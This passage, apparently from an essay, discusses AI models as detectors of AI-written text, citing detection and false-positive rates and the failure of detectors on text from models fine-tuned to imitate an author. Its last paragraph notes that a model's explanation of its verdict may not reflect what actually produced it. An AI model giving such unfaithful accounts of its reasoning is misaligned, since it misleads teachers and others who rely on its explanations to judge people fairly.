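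AI systems now offer another check on authorship. Desai and colleagues tested ten models on 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97 per cent of the texts that were entirely AI-generated. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. The ability is recent. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 55 per cent when judging who wrote the prose, compared with 94 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, from 2026. Russell's experts outperformed almost every automatic detector in their study, but the last model they faced was o1-pro, from December 2024, and they may not do as well with the models of 2026.

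These checks also need up-to-date records. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5 per cent of 812 news articles that were published after its release and that Pangram classified as human, a much higher rate than on older texts. Some of those articles may have come from newer AI systems, but nobody knows which. Pangram's failure in 2025 on excerpts from fine-tuned models also shows that a detector can do very well on ordinary AI text and still miss almost everything from a model trained to write like a particular author.

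Frontier models explain their verdicts too, often with quotations from the text. Opus 5.5's remarks about dates show that such an explanation may not reveal what led to the verdict. A teacher who suspects a student of using AI can still use the explanation to find passages worth examining. But if the model's explanation is that the sentences are too regular, she should compare them with the student's earlier essays before accusing the student.
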